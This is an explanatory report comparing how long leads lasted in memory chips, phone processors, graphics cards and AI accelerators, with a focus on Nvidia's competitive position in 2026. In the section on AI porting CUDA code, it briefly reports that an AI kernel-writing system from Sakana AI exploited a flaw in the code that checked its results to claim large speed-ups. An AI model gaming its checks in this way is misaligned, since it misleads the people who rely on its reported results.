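The shortage has also helped CXMT. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times as high as a year earlier, and its gross margin was almost 90%. High prices are giving it money to invest, much as the 1986 price floor did for the Koreans. Counterpoint Research expects prices to stay high in 2027, since most new factories won't open until 2028. But CXMT faces restrictions on importing critical equipment, whereas South Korea could buy whatever equipment it needed and imported 97% of it in 1989.

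CXMT has made less progress in HBM, which matters more for AI because Chinese accelerators need it. In June, *中國全力發展 HBM，長鑫存儲與三星、SK 海力士技術落差縮小至三年* (TechNews, 2026) cited a Korean newspaper's estimate that the gap with Samsung and SK Hynix had narrowed to about three years. In September, *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026) put CXMT one product generation behind, but three to five years behind in yield and performance. Both are rough press estimates.

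Reports also differ on whether CXMT has started producing HBM3E, partly because "production" can mean a trial run. 신 wrote in September that it had. In late October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) described production as still planned, with yields of 20% to 30%. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but did not name the manufacturer.

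If CXMT spends as much on each attempted stack as its competitors, a working stack costs 3.2 times as much at a 25% yield as at an 80% yield. CXMT may still find buyers in China, where memory is scarce, but it could not compete on price elsewhere.

CXMT could begin mass-producing HBM3E in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. SK Hynix did so in 2024, which would put CXMT three years behind. CXMT would be further behind in producing HBM3E at a competitive cost unless its yields had risen a great deal by then.

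## How long have design leads lasted in phone processors and graphics chips?

Phone processors and graphics chips are closer precedents for AI accelerators than memory chips or Intel's CPUs, because rival designers could order from the same foundries, so a lead had to come mostly from design, software or timing. Apple was about three years ahead of Qualcomm in phone processor speed for most of a decade, and has been about one year ahead since 2024. Before 2013, no company kept the lead in graphics cards for much more than three years, but Nvidia has held it since then.

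### Apple's three-year lead

In September 2013, Apple released the iPhone 5s with the A7, the first phone processor to handle 64 bits at a time instead of 32. People usually compare such chips with Geekbench, a program that times a processor on everyday tasks. Its single-core score uses only one of the processor's cores, the units that can each run a program independently. This score is a better test of design than the multi-core score, which a company can raise just by adding cores.

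Notebookcheck's *Comparison of smartphone and tablet processor performance* lists a Geekbench 3 score of 1,383 for Apple's A7 and 908 for the Snapdragon 800, the flagship chip of Apple's main rival, Qualcomm. The Snapdragon ran at 2.3 gigahertz and the A7 at only 1.3, so the A7 did about 2.7 times as much work per clock cycle. Qualcomm had no fast 64-bit core of its own ready, so its first 64-bit flagship, the Snapdragon 810, used ready-made cores from Arm, the British company whose instruction set nearly all phones use. The 810 reached phones in 2015, became notorious for overheating, and scored 1,094, still well below the A7.

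The table uses version 5.5, which covers the longest run of chips. The lag is the time between the dates when the first phones with each chip went on sale, rounded to the nearest half-year.

| Apple chip | Score | First Qualcomm chip to match it | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A9, September 2015 | 531 | Snapdragon 855, early 2019 | 744 | 3.5 years |
| A10, September 2016 | 777 | Snapdragon 865, early 2020 | 910 | 3.5 years |
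| A11, September 2017 | 927 | Snapdragon 865+, July 2020 | 980 | 3 years |
| A12, September 2018 | 1,118 | Snapdragon 888, January 2021 | 1,129 | 2.5 years |
| A13, September 2019 | 1,332 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, December 2022 | 1,489 | 3 years |
| A14, October 2020 | 1,589 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, October 2023 | 1,676 | 3 years |
| A15, September 2021 | 1,734 | Snapdragon 8 Elite, October 2024 | 2,192 | 3 years |
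| A16, September 2022 | 1,883 | Snapdragon 8 Elite, October 2024 | 2,192 | 2 years |
| A17 Pro, September 2023 | 2,138 | Snapdragon 8 Elite, October 2024 | 2,192 | 1 year |
| A18 Pro, September 2024 | 2,437 | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, September 2025 | 2,428 | 1 year |

The last row counts a difference of less than half a percent as a match. Since Qualcomm usually launches one flagship a year, a chip that narrowly misses a score can add almost a year to the lag. Samsung, which designed its own cores until it closed that design team in 2019, matched the A10 and A11 somewhat sooner than Qualcomm did.

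The ratio of Apple's performance to Qualcomm's fell for about six years before Qualcomm's lag began to shrink. The A11 was 2.4 times as fast as the best Snapdragon when it launched in 2017, and the A17 Pro was only 1.4 times as fast in 2023. Slower progress explains almost all of the decline. Apple's scores grew by 33% a year from the A7 to the A12, doubling every 2.5 years, and by 14% a year from the A12 to the A18 Pro, doubling every 5.3 years. With a constant three-year lag (L), these doubling times (D) give performance ratios (R) of 2.3 and 1.5 under the formula R = 2^(L/D).

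Manufacturing explains little of the gap. TSMC made both Apple's A13 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 865 on its 7-nanometre process, yet the A13 was 46% faster. In 2022, Qualcomm came close to isolating the effect of manufacturing when it moved one design from Samsung's foundry to TSMC's. The Samsung version, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, scored 1,236 and the TSMC version scored 1,321, a gain of 7%. Apple's A15 was 40% ahead of the Samsung version.

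### How Qualcomm shortened the lag

In 2021, Qualcomm paid about $1.4 billion for Nuvia, a start-up founded by people who had worked on chips at Apple, including Gerard Williams, the former chief architect of Apple's processor cores. Nuvia's work led to Qualcomm's Oryon cores, which reached phones in the Snapdragon 8 Elite about three and a half years after the purchase. That chip scored 31% higher than its predecessor and overtook three generations of Apple chips at once. Much of the know-how came with the people who had it, as it did when an engineer took Samsung's production methods to Hynix.

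The gap has not narrowed further since then. In *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 im Benchmark*, La Rocco compared the latest chips in September 2026 using Geekbench 6.3, whose scores are on a different scale from those above.

| Year | Apple | Qualcomm | Apple's single-core advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A18 Pro: 3,389 | Snapdragon 8 Elite: 3,191 | 6% |
| 2025 | A19 Pro: 3,905 | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5: 3,703 | 5% |
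| 2026 | A20 Pro: 4,744 | Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6: 4,257 | 11% |

Each new Snapdragon beats Apple's chip of the previous year but not the current one. Over these two years, Apple's scores grew by 18% a year and Qualcomm's by 15%, so Qualcomm is not on course to catch up. Qualcomm claims a 13% gain for its 2026 chip, most of it from a higher clock speed, and La Rocco suspects that the Oryon design is reaching its limits. Triggs (2026) measured a 10% gain in *Just how fast is the Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6?* and also found little sign of a better core. This pattern looks more like a one-off transfer of knowledge than a permanently faster rate of improvement.

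Apple's lead over Qualcomm depends on the test and the version of the benchmark. Qualcomm took a narrow multi-core lead in 2023, according to Notebookcheck's comparison of the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 and the A17 Pro. A year later, the Snapdragon in Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra led Apple's chip by 19.5% in multi-core speed, according to PhoneArena's *The impossible is about to happen*. Apple had caught up by 2026, with 12,800 points to Qualcomm's 12,710. In Geekbench 7.0, Notebookcheck found the A19 Pro only 1% ahead of the Galaxy S26 Ultra in single-core speed. Phones with the same Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 scored from 1,749 to 3,140, a far wider spread than the gap between Apple and Qualcomm.

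Early results can also mislead. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro storms Geekbench with near-5 GHz clocks* put Apple's single-core lead at 38%, based on one listing from an unreleased Android phone. Two weeks later, results from Qualcomm's reference phone put the lead at 11%.

### Why the fastest phone chip did not take over the market

Apple did not sell its processors to other phone makers. iPhones make up only roughly a fifth of smartphone sales, and every other manufacturer had to buy chips elsewhere or design its own. Qualcomm therefore kept its customers through a decade of chips slower than Apple's, and their orders paid for its next designs. Similarly, a better Google TPU reduces Google's own orders from Nvidia, but it takes Nvidia's other customers only to the extent that Google offers it to them.

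Speed was not decisive among companies that sold phone chips either. Texas Instruments gave up on phones in 2012 and Nvidia in 2014, though neither had particularly slow processors. In late 2014, Nvidia's Tegra K1 roughly matched Apple's A8X, a tablet chip from the same season, scoring 1,811 to the A8X's 1,812 in Notebookcheck's Geekbench 3 results.

Nvidia's weakness was the modem, which connects a phone to the mobile network. Qualcomm put the modem and the processor on one chip, while a phone maker that chose Texas Instruments or Nvidia usually had to buy a separate modem. Nvidia bought a modem company, Icera, in 2011 but began to wind it down in 2015. Nvidia gave up, as followers that are far behind do in the patent-race models, but the gap that mattered was in radio technology. Samsung and Apple were also designing more of their own processors, which left fewer large customers.

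MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer, succeeded with slower and cheaper chips. It passed Qualcomm in the third quarter of 2020, when Counterpoint Research put its share of smartphone processors at 31% and Qualcomm's at 29%. Its sales came largely from chips for inexpensive phones. The Dimensity 1000+, one of its best chips that year, scored 796 in Geekbench 5.5, compared with 910 for the Snapdragon 865. MediaTek could also buy core designs from Arm, as Huawei did for its Kirin chips before US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC.

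Newcomers can still enter the phone processor market by using ready-made cores. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, released its Xring O1 in 2025 with Arm cores. In 2026 its Xring O3 scored 3,699 for single-core speed, about the same as Qualcomm's flagship from the year before. It beat Apple's A20 Pro by 14% in multi-core speed, although Xiaomi's chip was in a tablet, which has more room for cooling than a phone.

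### Graphics leads before 2013

Nvidia came from the market for discrete graphics cards, which are separate boards that a buyer adds to a PC. The table shows which company had the fastest card with a single graphics chip. AMD bought ATI in 2006, so the two names refer to the same product line.

| Leader | Took the lead with | Lost it to | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3dfx | Voodoo Graphics, late 1996 | Nvidia GeForce 256, October 1999 | 3 years |
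| Nvidia | GeForce 256, October 1999 | ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, August 2002 | 3 years |
| ATI | Radeon 9700 Pro, August 2002 | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra, spring 2004 | Under 2 years |
| Nvidia | GeForce 8800 GTX, November 2006 | AMD Radeon HD 5870, September 2009 | 3 years |
| AMD | Radeon HD 5870, September 2009 | Nvidia GeForce GTX 480, March 2010 | 6 months |
| Nvidia | GeForce GTX 480, March 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970, January 2012 | Under 2 years |
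| Nvidia | GeForce GTX 780 Ti, November 2013 | – | 13 years so far |

In the gaps, from 2004 to 2006 and from 2012 to 2013, the two companies traded narrow leads. The exact dates are debatable because a card can be faster in some games and slower in others, but shifting them slightly would not change the pattern.

3dfx had strong software lock-in because many early 3D games used Glide, a programming interface that worked only on its cards. Microsoft's Direct3D and the open standard OpenGL then let developers write a game once for every brand, and Glide stopped mattering within a few years. 3dfx also drove away customers in 1999 by buying the board maker STB and selling its own cards, which led the other board makers it had supplied to turn to Nvidia. Its next major product, the Voodoo 5, was late, and when it arrived in mid-2000 Nvidia was already selling the successor to the GeForce 256.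 3dfx agreed to sell its main assets to Nvidia that December, four years after its first success.

The Radeon 9700 shows how timing can give one customer of a foundry a lead over another. ATI used TSMC's established 150-nanometre process. Nvidia designed its competing chip, the GeForce FX, for the newer 130-nanometre process, which was not ready in time. The GeForce FX went on sale about half a year after the Radeon, had a noisy fan, and was slower in games that used the latest version of Direct3D. By 2004, ATI was selling more desktop graphics cards than Nvidia.

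Four years after the Radeon 9700, Nvidia regained a clear lead with the GeForce 8800. Earlier chips had separate circuits for calculating shapes and colours, and one set often sat idle while the other was busy. The 8800 replaced both with a pool of identical processors that could do either job. AMD released a competing chip six months later, but it was slower. In 2008, AMD competed on price instead, with the $299 Radeon HD 4870. Nvidia's GTX 280 was still faster, but within weeks Nvidia had to cut its price from $649 to $499.

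### Graphics market share since 2014

AMD's share of desktop graphics cards fell from about 38% to 18% in the year to mid-2015, after Nvidia launched the GTX 970 and 980. It recovered to about a third in 2018, when cryptocurrency miners were buying cards of every kind, and then fell again. The recent figures come from the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, as reported in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026) and TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*.

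| Quarter | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 84% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 92% | 7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 94% | 5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 89% | 9% |

AMD lost two-thirds of its market share during 2025 even though it launched a new generation of cards that March. Its partial recovery in 2026 is weak evidence about its technology. TechPowerUp attributes much of the recovery to a shortage of Nvidia cards, and Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) notes that there were no new products to attract buyers. AI demand had driven up the price of memory, and the whole market shrank to 11.2 million cards.

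These shares count only desktop cards, not laptops or game consoles. AMD supplies the graphics for both the PlayStation and the Xbox, so its share of the whole gaming market is larger than 9%, and it has more customers to help pay for its designs.

### Why did the lead stop changing hands?

A lack of rivals is the weakest explanation. In the late 1990s, 3dfx, Nvidia and ATI competed with Matrox, S3 and several others. By 2002, only Nvidia and ATI were still serious competitors in fast gaming cards, yet the lead passed between them repeatedly over the next decade. A third company has not made much difference either. Intel entered the market in the third quarter of 2022, according to TechPowerUp, and had about 2% of the market four years later.

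Slower manufacturing progress explains more. AMD took the lead in 2009 and 2012 partly by being first to build high-end cards on a new TSMC process. After 2012, graphics chips stayed on the 28-nanometre process for about four years, so AMD had no new process to exploit. Nvidia meanwhile got much more performance out of the old one. AMD had a newer process again in 2019, when it released the Radeon VII on TSMC's 7-nanometre process while Nvidia was still using 12-nanometre. The Radeon VII still did not beat Nvidia's best card, because Nvidia's design advantage by then outweighed a full step in manufacturing.

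The timing is also consistent with changes in research spending. Between 2011 and 2015, AMD's annual research budget fell by about a third, to less than $1 billion, while Nvidia's rose by about a third, to $1.3 billion. AMD's budget also had to cover CPUs. Nvidia now sells about ten times as many desktop graphics cards as AMD, which adds to its advantage by spreading design costs over more cards.

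But a company with a small budget can still make a comeback. In the same years, AMD was developing EPYC and its other new CPUs, which eventually overtook Intel's even though Intel spent about ten times as much on research. AMD seems to have had only enough money to catch up in one market at a time, and it put CPUs first. It also benefited when Intel got stuck at 10 nanometres. Nvidia has made no mistake of that size in graphics since the GeForce FX.

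Nvidia's exclusive gaming software came too late to explain how it pulled ahead of AMD. Games written for Direct3D run on either company's cards, and AMD lost half its market share in 2014 and 2015, when Nvidia had little gaming software that AMD could not match. In 2018, Nvidia introduced DLSS with its RTX cards. DLSS uses a neural network to produce sharp images with less computation. It works only on Nvidia cards, and it may help explain why market share no longer follows performance as it did in 2004.

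In December 2020, AMD's Radeon RX 6900 XT nearly matched Nvidia's best card in ordinary games and cost $999 instead of $1,499, but it was slower at ray tracing, a more realistic way of drawing light. AMD's market share stayed at around a fifth over the following year. Supply may have mattered as much as software, because AMD had to divide its share of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers between graphics cards, CPUs and a new generation of consoles.

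## What keeps Nvidia ahead when rival chips match it on paper?

AMD's best accelerator of 2025 had a slightly higher 16-bit peak speed than Nvidia's, but Nvidia still sold far more. Nvidia's chips have better-tuned software and faster connections. Nvidia has also reserved much of the supply chain, and it releases a new design every year. Its software advantage is shrinking for the largest buyers, but its supply advantage was still growing in late 2026.

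### How AMD caught up on paper

In 2017, Nvidia's best data-centre GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's on 16-bit numbers, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. By 2025, AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. AMD's 16-bit speed relative to Nvidia's therefore grew 5.7-fold in eight years, or about 24% a year.

That average is misleading because most of the catching up happened early. The table shows the best chip each company had released by the end of the year, as rated by its maker in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

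| Year | Nvidia | AMD | Faster on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100: 125 | MI25: 25 | Nvidia, 5.1× |
| 2020 | A100: 312 | MI100: 185 | Nvidia, 1.7× |
| 2021 | A100: 312 | MI250X: 383 | AMD, 1.2× |
| 2022 | H100: 989 | MI250X: 383 | Nvidia, 2.6× |
| 2023 | H100: 989 | MI300X: 1,307 | AMD, 1.3× |
| 2024 | B200: 2,250 | MI325X: 1,307 | Nvidia, 1.7× |
| 2025 | B300: 2,250 | MI355X: 2,517 | AMD, 1.1× |

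AMD made its largest gain in 2020, when it added circuits like Nvidia's tensor cores, three years after Nvidia introduced them. Since then, Nvidia's big improvements have come in even-numbered years and AMD's in odd-numbered ones. Nvidia led by a factor of 1.7 in both 2020 and 2024, so AMD made no lasting progress in between. Extending the 24% trend would wrongly predict that AMD's chips will be twice as fast as Nvidia's by 2028.

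Nvidia's 7.15-fold lead in 32-bit speed in 2025 is misleading too. Nvidia's figure is for the 19-bit TensorFloat-32 format, while AMD's is for full 32-bit arithmetic, because AMD removed the circuits for a similar format from the MI355X. AMD is 63 times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither 32-bit nor 64-bit speed matters much for AI. Memory is nearly equal, at 288 gigabytes for the MI355X and 270 for the B300.

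### Peak speed and delivered speed

No chip reaches its peak speed in real work, and AMD's have fallen further short than Nvidia's. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis timed large 16-bit matrix multiplications on both companies' chips. AMD's MI300X is rated 32% faster than Nvidia's H100, but it ran 14% slower in the test. It reached about 620 trillion operations per second, 47% of its rating, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion, 73% of its rating.

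A shortfall of that size would cancel out AMD's lower prices. In 2025, an MI355X cost 64% as much as a B300 and had about the same peak 8-bit speed. If the MI355X fell short of its peak by as much as the MI300X did, it would deliver about 65% of the B300's useful speed, and the two would cost about the same per useful operation. AMD's software has improved since that test, so its chips may now be the better buy for some work.

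MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, is the main public record of delivered speed. Companies submit results from their own systems and review each other's. The table draws on Schilling's *MLPerf Training v6.0* for June, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) for September, and Nvidia's own account, Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026), for November. Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.

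| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Training | Nvidia's largest entry used about 8,000 GPUs, AMD's used 8 |
| September 2026 | Inference, DeepSeek-R1 | AMD came first with 512 MI355Xs; Nvidia's Blackwell entries used 288 GPUs |
| September 2026 | Inference, GPT-OSS 120B | Nvidia's GB300 came first among systems with 8 and with 72 GPUs |
| September 2026 | Inference, Llama 2 70B | AMD beat Nvidia's GB200 |
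| November 2026 | Training | Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 |

AMD placed first on DeepSeek-R1, but it used 78% more GPUs than Nvidia's Blackwell entries, so the result doesn't mean its chips were faster. The inference results do suggest that AMD's MI355X can compete with Blackwell on some models. But in the same round, a 72-GPU Nvidia Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300.

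Training results favour Nvidia more strongly. On a test based on DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia cut training time from 16 minutes to about four by going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs, so the speedup was close to proportional to the number of chips. AMD entered only eight GPUs, and a customer planning to train a model on thousands of AMD chips could not find a comparable MLPerf result. AMD may have had reasons other than poor performance for entering so few, such as the cost of taking part.

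Google is a stronger rival in training. Google (2026) published ten results in the November round, some on its TPU v7 and some on Nvidia GPUs. Schilling, in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, judged that Google had kept pace with Nvidia. Public results for Amazon's Trainium are much scarcer. Nvidia says it won every test in the November round, while Rojas (2026), in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, credits Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack with six of the seven. Both could be right if an older Nvidia system won the seventh.

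Nvidia's most impressive claim comes from a new MLPerf test of AI agents. Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin did over ten times as much work per watt as the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. The test compared 32 Vera Rubin GPUs, which produced 41,414 tokens per second, with 48 GB300 GPUs, which produced 2,210. That is a 28-fold difference per GPU, and better hardware can't plausibly explain all of it when the gain in the other inference test was 95%. The GB300 system was handling only 48 requests at once, compared with 1,024 for Vera Rubin, so its set-up was probably unfavourable. MLCommons had also not yet verified the Vera Rubin result.

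### How CUDA locks customers in

Developers usually write AI models in PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta. PyTorch splits a model into operations such as matrix multiplications and runs each one using a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, many of these kernels come from CUDA libraries: cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for neural networks and NCCL for moving data between GPUs. The same model can run on another company's chip only if that chip has a kernel for every operation the model uses, and it will run fast only if those kernels are well tuned.

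AMD's alternative to CUDA, ROCm, is similar enough that a tool called HIPIFY can translate much CUDA code automatically, but the translated code may be slow. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre GPUs in groups of 64, so code tuned for one can leave part of the other idle. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider CUDA's libraries more efficient, more widely used and better supported than those of ROCm or Intel's oneAPI, although they did not test the software themselves.

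Developers can also avoid CUDA. Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels, can be compiled for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Google's XLA compiler turns a whole model into code for TPUs, so programmers need to write few kernels by hand.

TPUs long worked best with JAX, Google's framework, which put off developers who used PyTorch. In October 2026, Google introduced TorchTPU, open-source software that runs PyTorch programs on TPUs with few changes, according to ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026), a summary of a Motley Fool article. Amazon has announced a similar product, TorchNeuron, for Trainium, and Meta is working with both companies. ServerNews cautions that PyTorch programs may still run slower on TPUs and Trainium than on Nvidia's GPUs, because developers have optimised PyTorch for CUDA.

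The cost of moving software off Nvidia's chips is mostly fixed, so CUDA protects Nvidia's sales to small customers much better than its sales to hyperscalers. Suppose a company needs 50 engineers for a year, at $500,000 each, to move its programs from Nvidia to AMD. If AMD's MI355X is as fast in practice as Nvidia's B300 and costs $15,500 less, the company recovers the $25 million after buying about 1,600 chips. A company that needs only 100 chips would save only $1.6 million on them, so it should stay with Nvidia.

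Nvidia is also expanding into software that works with several companies' chips. In November 2026, it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Hugging Face's programming libraries support AMD's, Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. If support for those rival chips got worse, smaller companies could find it harder to switch from Nvidia.

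### Can AI do the porting?

AI coding agents are well suited to porting kernels because a computer can check the work by running the old and new kernels on the same inputs, comparing the outputs and measuring the speed. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests many versions of a program, made one of the main kernels for training Gemini 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. In January 2026, a programmer reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had ported a program's CUDA code to ROCm in about half an hour. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so a first working port probably takes little effort now for many programs.

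Making the port fast and reliable is harder. Automatic checks can also miss problems. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from AI-written CUDA kernels, but other programmers soon found that its system had exploited a flaw in the code that checked the results. There is little public evidence that a major AI developer has used agents to move a whole production system away from CUDA. The January example shows that porting can be quick, but it doesn't show how hard it is to match Nvidia's speed across thousands of chips.

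Nvidia also benefits when programming takes less work. Its software improvements raised MLPerf inference speeds by up to 1.6 times from one round to the next, according to HardverFokusz.hu. AI will weaken Nvidia's software advantage only if it speeds up rivals' tuning more than Nvidia's. That is likely at first, because a chip running at 47% of its peak has more room for improvement than one running at 73%.

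### Connections between chips

Many large language models contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Companies spread the experts across many GPUs, so data has to move between GPUs repeatedly while the model writes an answer. Nvidia's NVLink connections carry 1.8 terabytes per second in and out of each Blackwell GPU, around ten times as much as the network between racks.

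Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack, while AMD's standard MI355X servers connect eight. AMD designed its next accelerators, the MI400 series, for a 72-GPU rack called Helios, which it planned to ship from the second half of 2026. Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks shipped around the end of 2024, so AMD was at least a year and a half behind in rack design, compared with about nine months in peak 8-bit chip speed.

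Nvidia has no such lead over Google, which can connect up to 9,216 TPU v7s in one group. But each TPU connects directly to only a few neighbours, so data may have to pass through several chips to cross the group, while NVLink's switches let any GPU in a rack reach any other at full speed.

### Reserved supplies

Nvidia and its rivals share many suppliers, but few rivals can match the scale of Nvidia's orders. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia's cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of production, or just over a year and a half if costs keep doubling every year.

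Nvidia's capacity reservations extend well beyond TSMC. In October, it announced deals with six suppliers of packaging, chip testing, optical parts and substrates, the layered boards that connect dies to the rest of the system. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia has now reserved capacity at nearly every stage of the supply chain through 2028. In November, Nvidia announced a further deal under which the Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. The full expansion should be ready in the third quarter of 2028.

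These deals help pay for new factories, so they don't simply take existing capacity away from rivals. But AMD can't use the capacity dedicated to Nvidia, and a newcomer has to find its own. Anthropic, which plans to design an accelerator, has already asked SK Hynix about memory, according to the Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives.

A shortage encourages hyperscalers to try any chip they can get, but it also limits how many alternatives to Nvidia's chips the industry can make. Google's suppliers still doubled the computing capacity of their TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026, so Nvidia's supply reservations have not shut out its largest rivals. The reservations are also a risk for Nvidia, which might have to pay for parts it can't use if demand falls.

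### A new design every year

Nvidia now completely redesigns its accelerators every year. Vera Rubin began shipping in volume in the quarter to October 2026, about a year after AMD's MI355X matched Blackwell's peak speed. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

This pace is hard for a newcomer to match. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, was due to enter data centres in late 2026, and its partner Broadcom expects to update it in 2028 and then every year. At the recent rate of progress, if a rival chip equals Nvidia's best at launch, Nvidia's best will be 2.6 times as fast as that chip two years later. OpenAI can still benefit if Jalapeno is cheap enough, but it can't rely on a lead in speed.

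Nvidia's sales easily pay for the redesigns. Nvidia reported operating expenses, which include research, of $8.4 billion in the quarter to July 2026. That is more than AMD's data-centre revenue in the previous calendar quarter, but less than 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia can also buy technology it lacks. In December 2025, it agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for technology and staff from Groq, a start-up that designed chips for fast inference.

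### The challengers in 2026

Mitesh Agrawal, who runs the chip start-up Positron, told Bloomberg that a company isn't really a competitor to Nvidia unless it has at least a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. The table applies his test to figures from the same article on Advisor Perspectives. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or about $385 billion a year at that rate.

| Company | Annual sales | Compared with Nvidia |
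|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, AI chips | $56 billion expected in 2026 | 15% |
| AMD, data centres | $27 billion at the mid-2026 rate | 7% |
| Amazon, all its chips | over $25 billion at the mid-2026 rate | over 6% |

Only Broadcom passes, and it designs chips with Google, Meta and others instead of selling its own accelerators. The comparison favors AMD and Amazon because their figures include CPUs, but revenue understates how much computing capacity Google and Amazon get from their cheaper custom chips.

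Google and Amazon have started to compete directly for Nvidia's customers. Google began selling TPU systems to other companies in early 2026 and has since introduced a version for businesses, the TPU 8tx. Oracle will offer TPUs from 2027 in its cloud, where many companies already keep their databases. ServerNews reports that Amazon is also willing to sell Trainium chips to other companies' data centres.

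AI developers are also reducing their dependence on Nvidia. Anthropic has contracts worth tens of billions of dollars to use chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. OpenAI will use the Jalapeno chip only for inference at first and keep training on Nvidia's GPUs, but it may eventually let other businesses use Jalapeno. Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies working on AI chips. Few have large orders, though Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, has a contract worth tens of billions of dollars.

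### Are customers leaving Nvidia?

Reports from 2026 seem to disagree about whether Nvidia's lead is holding. In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference. In November, The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals were starting to win over customers and gave the example of Cirrascale, a cloud company with 25 data centres.

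Because the market is growing so fast, rivals can win many new customers without taking much of Nvidia's share. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. AMD's data-centre revenue had also more than doubled by the middle of the year, and Amazon's chip sales were growing by over 100%.

Most large customers are adding other chips but still buy Nvidia's. About a quarter of Amazon's capital spending still goes to Nvidia. Meta has signed deals with nearly every important chip company, but its spending on Nvidia still rose in 2026. In October, Nvidia invested $3 billion in Meta, which agreed to install more Vera Rubin systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026). The investment is small next to Meta's spending on data centres, so it probably explains little of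 Meta's demand.

Nvidia's revenue by customer type is better evidence of pressure from custom chips. secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses, with the second figure up 195% in a year. These figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71% and their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 69% to 56%. Nvidia is growing more slowly among the customers that can most easily afford to leave CUDA, as the switching-cost calculation predicts. Smaller clouds also grew quickly for other reasons, including demand from AI developers that rent chips from them.

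Jensen Huang's brief departure has probably changed little so far. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*), and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November while its board's investigation continued. Before he returned, The Information expected his exit to push more customers towards rivals. Nvidia's latest results cover a period that ended before he resigned, so they can't show whether any customers changed their plans.

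If Nvidia's lead weakens, its prices may fall before its sales do, as happened with Intel's PC processors. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027. But Shilov reports rising costs, and Nvidia has told some of its largest customers that many server prices will rise by more than 15%. A company losing buyers to cheaper chips would be more likely to cut prices, so for now higher costs better explain the expected fall in margin.

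## How fast should a lead in AI accelerators be expected to erode?

A rival will probably match Nvidia's delivered performance two to seven years after December 2026, and Nvidia will probably lose half its share of new AI computing capacity four to nine years after that date. These ranges are this reference's own estimates, based on how long earlier chip leads lasted and adjusted for how accelerators differ.

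### How long earlier leads lasted

The table counts years from the start of each lead. A dash means there is no comparable figure, often because the leader did not sell its chips to other companies.

| Leader | Lead began | Years until a rival matched it | Years until it lost first place or half its share | What ended or preserved the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, DRAM | 1970 | 9 | 10 | Japanese makers developed two generations at once |
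| Japanese makers, DRAM | About 1980 | 11 | 12 | Samsung bought better equipment in a recession |
| Samsung, DRAM | 1992 | 32 | 33 | Heavy investment preserved it; HBM ended it |
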